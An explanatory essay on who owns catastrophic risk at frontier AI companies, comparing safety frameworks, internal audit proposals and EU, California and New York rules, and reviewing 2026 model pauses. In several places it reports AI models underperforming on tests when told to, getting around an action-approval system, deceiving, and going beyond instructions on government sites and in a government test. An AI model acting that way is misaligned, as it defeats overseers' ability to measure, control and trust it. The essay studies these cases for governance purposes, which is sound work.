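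If Anthropic had built Astra, it would probably have described the danger in a Risk Report. By that summer, the Trust could have asked outside experts to review the report, and the board and the Trust would have had to approve the release if Anthropic had justified it by pointing to rival models. GovAI's account suggests that the executives would not have needed that approval if Anthropic had judged its safeguards sufficient, as OpenAI did.

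### What twelve frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison so far. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

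The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The results for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, were similarly low:

- The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related post without describing it in detail.
- Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal audit.
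- The median for governance as a whole was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

The last result is encouraging in one way, because companies know how to appoint a risk officer or an auditor even though nobody knows how to measure some of the dangers of AI precisely. The 55-point gap between 20% and 75% was the widest in the study, which suggests that many developers could improve their governance without waiting for new science.

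Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified, which makes it hard to assign an owner to those risks. A company that tests only for the dangers on its list could repeat GM's mistake with the ignition switch.

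The study scores written commitments, as its researchers stress, and a company might do more or less than it has promised. The scores also reflect only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so Anthropic's 75% for a risk officer does not show whether the officer was independent of research. Scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, so a company that disagrees with their view of good risk management would also disagree with its score.

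The little public evidence on practice comes mostly from the companies. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses, including a round of tests that it had finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders often cannot tell a reasonable revision from a weaker promise, especially when a company does not explain its changes.

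The scores are already out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks have changed most visibly. The Trust's power over outside reviews would probably raise Anthropic's governance score. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws. It lists a chief compliance officer and a head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but it does not put any executive in charge of risk as a whole or describe an internal audit role for safety.

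### Schuett's case for three lines and an auditor

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett says he thinks AI developers should adopt the three lines model, although he found no good studies showing that it reduces risk. Managers of research and product development would form the first line and own the risks of the models they build. Legal, security and AI governance staff would help the risk function in the second line, and internal audit would be the third.

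He expects three benefits. A developer that had to write down who covers each risk would find the ones nobody covered. Somebody would notice when safety practices were not working. And the board would have a source of information besides the executives it is supposed to oversee.

The third benefit is perhaps the most relevant to OpenAI, where the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions but relies heavily on the chief executive's reports. With Astra, an internal auditor could have checked whether each paused project met the new security rules before it restarted, whether the Safety Advisory Group had recorded its advice, and whether staff paused work after 30 minutes of doubt. The auditor would not have needed to know more about AI than the researchers to make these checks.

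Schuett developed this idea in a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. He argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that developers may struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use. Internal auditors could tell the board how large the risks are and how well the company manages them, and could receive reports from whistleblowers. He presents an internal audit function as an obvious first step but accepts that it may not be enough.

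He also admits three limits:

- *Internal audit adds friction.* Researchers have to keep records and answer questions, and a company in a close race may lose days or weeks. Some friction is the purpose of a check, but an audit that delays a security fix could make things worse.

- *Senior managers can capture the auditors.* If the chief executive controls the head of audit's pay and career, the audit reports may become gentler. Reporting to the board helps, provided that the directors appoint the auditor and read the reports.

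- *The benefits depend on the auditors' ability.* An auditor with a background in accounts could confirm that staff had run every required test, but would probably not suspect that a model had deliberately done badly on one.

Astra's system card describes a model that could underperform in this way without detection when staff instructed it to, which makes the last limit more serious. An audit can show that a company followed its process, but someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether the process still works.

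Schuett's scheme would also change who owns the risk. At OpenAI the chief executive accepts it, and at Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted it together. In Schuett's scheme the people who run research would own it first, as lending managers do in a bank. A head of research might choose safer training methods if their job depended on the result. But a bank can absorb one lending manager's mistakes, whereas one very bad release could harm many people outside the company, so it makes sense for the chief executive to keep the final decision on the most dangerous models.

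### What the EU expects

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on responsibility, and Meta refused to sign.

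In Commitment 8 of that chapter, companies promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code has four roles, which closely follow the three lines model with the board added at the top. Companies have some freedom in how they fill them, but the Code describes arrangements that it presumes to be adequate:

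- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or of products. They pass parts of it down to the managers below them.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to an executive, such as a CRO, who must not also run research or product development.
- *Assurance* belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit team and outside checks where appropriate. This person reports on whether the company's risk management is adequate.

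The rule against combining support and monitoring with research would be a problem for any company whose chief science officer was also its main safety officer, as at Anthropic in October 2024. Under the Code, that person could own the risk but could not be the executive who monitors the risk owners. The company could still argue that another arrangement is adequate, because the Code's arrangement is not the only way to comply.

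Companies also promise to encourage a healthy attitude to risk, for example by letting staff challenge decisions and not punishing those who report concerns to the authorities. Whether companies keep these promises is harder to verify than an organisation chart, but GM's committees show why it matters.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It places its strongest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure it is carried out, and how the company reviews its safety tests when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

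SB 53 does not specify whom a company must put in charge. A developer could name its chief executive, a committee or a new officer, and comply with this part of the law as long as it described the arrangement and kept to it. The law does require large developers to give staff a channel for anonymously reporting serious dangers, and to pass those reports regularly to their officers and directors. A researcher's concern could therefore reach the board without their manager's approval.

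A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because a precise one, such as requiring a named officer to approve every release, is easier to break than a promise to involve "appropriate" leaders. Regulators avoided this problem in their Y2K letters to banks by setting the duties themselves.

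New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect at the start of 2027. The bill legislators passed that June would have required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor and legislators then agreed to amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, with published frameworks and a new state office to oversee developers. The original wording was closer to naming a risk owner, though responsibility for compliance is narrower than responsibility for the risk itself.

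### Has OpenAI filled the EU's four roles?

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, going by the date on the accompanying announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The table below combines that document with the older *Preparedness Framework* and the company's August statement. The last column is a judgement.

| Role in the EU Code | Who seems to hold it at OpenAI | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
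| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes; the parent organisation's Safety and Security Committee also reviews decisions | Yes |
| Ownership | The chief executive or a designate accepts the risk; research leaders cover three subjects | Mostly |
| Support and monitoring | The head of safety and the Safety Advisory Group | Probably, but their independence from research is unclear |
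| Assurance | Legal and compliance staff review whether the company follows its processes; outside experts may test models | No named person or internal audit team |

The clearest gap is in assurance for decisions about dangerous models. OpenAI has regular outside audits and certifications for its information security, including who can reach its customers' data, but it describes nothing as systematic for these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group may ask outside experts for their opinions, but it doesn't have to. The auditor in the EU's scheme would report to the board, or a similarly independent body, on whether the group and the executives were doing their jobs.

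There is a less obvious gap in who owns these risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence elections; and loss of control over a model. The three research leaders listed in OpenAI's August statement covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. None of them was responsible for manipulation, and self-improvement is only part of loss of control.

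Judging by the published documents, manipulation is the risk at OpenAI most likely to belong to several teams with none answerable for the whole. This seems to stem from the company's older *Preparedness Framework*. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped handling persuasion under that framework and moved it to its rules for how models behave and how people may use them. The EU Code later required signatories to assess manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to deal with it mainly by watching for misuse after release. The people monitoring misuse may well have a capable manager, and the chief executive still answers for the release.

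OpenAI's public document is only a summary of the framework that the Code requires, so the EU's regulators may have seen names that the public has not. The part on responsibility mainly assigns compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo for California's law and OpenAI Ireland for the EU Code. This establishes which company a regulator can pursue, as the tribunal's decision did for Air Canada, but not whom employees should call when they notice a risk that is not on the list.

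## Have AI developers' risk owners been able to delay or stop a model?

AI developers have delayed, narrowed or abandoned several models for safety reasons, most of them in 2026. These cases show that a company's leaders can hold a model back when they want to. It is harder to tell whether a risk owner could do so against the chief executive's wishes, because in the best-documented cases the chief executive publicly supported the decision. In the older cases where people inside a company disagreed, those who urged caution usually lost.

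### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company did not offer it to the public. It gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

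Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from" the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons and the dangers of AI acting or doing research by itself, and Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was still low. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes that assessment, but the document attributes the separate decision to restrict Mythos Preview only to "we".

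Anthropic's leaders therefore showed more restraint than their rules required, which is to their credit, but they could have reversed the decision without breaking the policy. The restriction ultimately gave the company time. In June, Anthropic released a more capable successor in two forms: Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a few trusted partners.

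Anthropic also delayed its own staff's access to Mythos Preview. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing wide use inside the company, in case the model damaged internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Late in its evaluations, Anthropic discovered mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much, so whoever cleared the model in February probably had incomplete information.

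### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development of GPT-6 Astra, which reached users about four weeks later. This was one of several interruptions at the company that year. In July, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of another new model, which could work for long periods and had found ways around the system that approved its actions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company has not publicly named that model.

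OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

Two days after that report, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns, and quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had scored poorly on tests of whether it behaved as intended. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to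 deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

Beaumont called this a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, which matches Jackson's account. Either way, it is the best example of staff concerns stopping a model. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most welcome. But executives were due to meet President Trump that day to discuss AI, so looking careful had some advantage.

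Jain explained the decision, but the reports do not establish whether she made it, recommended it to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or announced his decision. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right choice but that no private company should be making such choices. His argument is strongest when the safety staff object and the chief executive wants to go ahead, but no such case has become public.

### Anthropic's training pause

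Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if their abilities outpaced its ability to control them, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world might be less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued.

Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. It disclosed the pause only around the start of September, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards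 in its latest report. Both statements could be true, because a company can pause when it does not have to. But readers of the August statement would not have guessed that Anthropic had halted, or was about to halt, some of its training.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". Some of the people in charge seem to agree. More than 1,100 employees of four companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024; and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. These three have as much formal power over their companies'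 models as anyone, so their support for the letter suggests that competition limits them more than a lack of authority does.

### Google's chatbots

The best-known cases at Google are older and concern ordinary chatbot errors more than catastrophe. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused to release a chatbot that the engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had built several years earlier. At least once, the executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 to start a company.

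Google was in more of a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that reviewers had judged Google's chatbot, Bard, unready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for such reviews, had overruled them shortly before the launch. Gennai disputed this, saying she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental release.

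By her account, the reviewers were advisers and the senior leaders owned the risk. That is a legitimate arrangement, but how much the leaders wanted to launch mattered more than the reviewers' standing. The company had kept a chatbot from the public for years, then released one within months of a competitor's success.

### Microsoft's test in India

The clearest reported bypass involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had set up to review major models and approve them before anyone outside the two companies used them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased.

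Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some of them had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo also claimed that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release, but he said he had heard this from colleagues.

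In her 2025 book about Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey wrote that OpenAI's directors found out about the test when an employee stopped one of the independent directors, who was leaving a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the test in the meeting. Hagey also wrote that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

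The joint board was weak because it did not control the software. On paper, it could delay a release by doing nothing, as the biosafety committees could delay an experiment, but Microsoft already had the model and could put it into Bing without asking the board.

### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that he had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received its 20%.

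OpenAI said it was integrating the staff more closely with the rest of its research, and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of the scientific side. He left for Anthropic that August. Safety researchers who work among the people building the models can learn about problems sooner. But Leike's complaint was about resources, and a researcher inside someone else's team has even less say over computing power than the head of a separate one.

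In October 2024 OpenAI broke up another group, the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to work more independently. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and spread the other members around the company. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. Closing the team removed a source of internal criticism, but the team had no power to stop a model.

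The Preparedness team was closer to release decisions, because it tested models for the abilities listed in OpenAI's framework. Its leadership changed often.

| Period | Head of preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| From July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng | Weng left the company that November, and Quiñonero Candela had moved to recruitment by July 2025 |
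| Second half of 2025 | No permanent head | OpenAI advertised the post in December, with a salary of $555,000 plus shares |
| From February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | In August OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded the team, and said that Jain oversaw the work |

Four people held the post in 28 months, apart from the gap. None of these moves is known to have been a punishment, and people change jobs quickly in AI. But a new head needs time to learn which test results to distrust and which colleagues to press, and one who expects to move elsewhere in the company may be reluctant to make enemies there. The gap came in the months before the models that caused so much trouble in 2026.

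### The three dismissals

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026), gives both accounts:

- OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe what they had shared.
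- The researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Their letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

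The dispute is about what the dismissed employees told outsiders and whether their jobs allowed it. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed them or that it had invited METR in. A company can reasonably dismiss someone for leaking secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without making the leak worse. But an outside evaluator depends on staff who will talk freely, and the remaining staff now have to guess what they are allowed to say.

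The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The board's committee is best placed to settle the matter because it can demand the evidence from both sides. Even a short published finding from the committee would be more useful than either side's account.

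### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described a wider disagreement. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

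OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources cannot show what share of several thousand employees hold these views, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not deny that the debate was happening. In their replies, they described what they might do but did not say who would decide.

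### Independence, job security and access to the board

The expense of the 2026 delays is a reason to take them seriously. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so their executives had reasons to show progress as well as caution. But because the leaders and the safety staff wanted the same thing, outsiders did not learn how independent the safety staff were.

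There is no public evidence that OpenAI's heads of preparedness had the protection from dismissal that chief risk officers have at the largest US national banks. The three researchers were further down the organisation and would not have had it even at a bank, but their job security still matters because a risk owner can only act on what such people are willing to report.

A board with full legal authority can still have its decisions reversed. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so this was not a test of a risk decision. But employees and investors had reversed the board's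 use of its strongest power, and a director who wanted to block a release over the chief executive's objections would have to consider that.

The India test shows that access to the board is of little use if nobody passes on bad news. OpenAI's directors could have asked Altman anything, but they did not know there was a problem.

### What outsiders cannot see

Public evidence is mostly about releases, because that is when companies publish safety reports. A model used only inside the company can also do harm, since it may have access to the company's code, computers and research. Staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before Anthropic announced it, although some outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model by then. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model only if the company itself decides that the model could add significantly to the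 risks from its public ones.

Companies leave things out of what they publish. Anthropic removed some passages from its report on the risk that Mythos Preview might sabotage its work. It let technical staff and an internal team that tests its arguments read the full text, promised some outside reviewers the same access, and asked all of them whether the cuts were justified. That is a better safeguard than most, but readers still have to trust the reviewers.

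Neither company routinely publishes its advisers' recommendations, so outsiders cannot count how often a chief executive overruled them. Successful objections are also hard to count, because there is no public record when a researcher persuades a manager to drop a risky experiment. The known cases may therefore make safety staff look weaker than they are.

Some of the people Mills spoke to want companies to keep their most advanced models in-house and sell only products built with them. That could reduce the danger from criminals, but it could also remove the release decision, which is when outsiders now learn most about a model. A company can restrict a model and still explain it, as Anthropic did when it published a long safety report on Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public. But Anthropic chose to publish that report and could choose differently next time.
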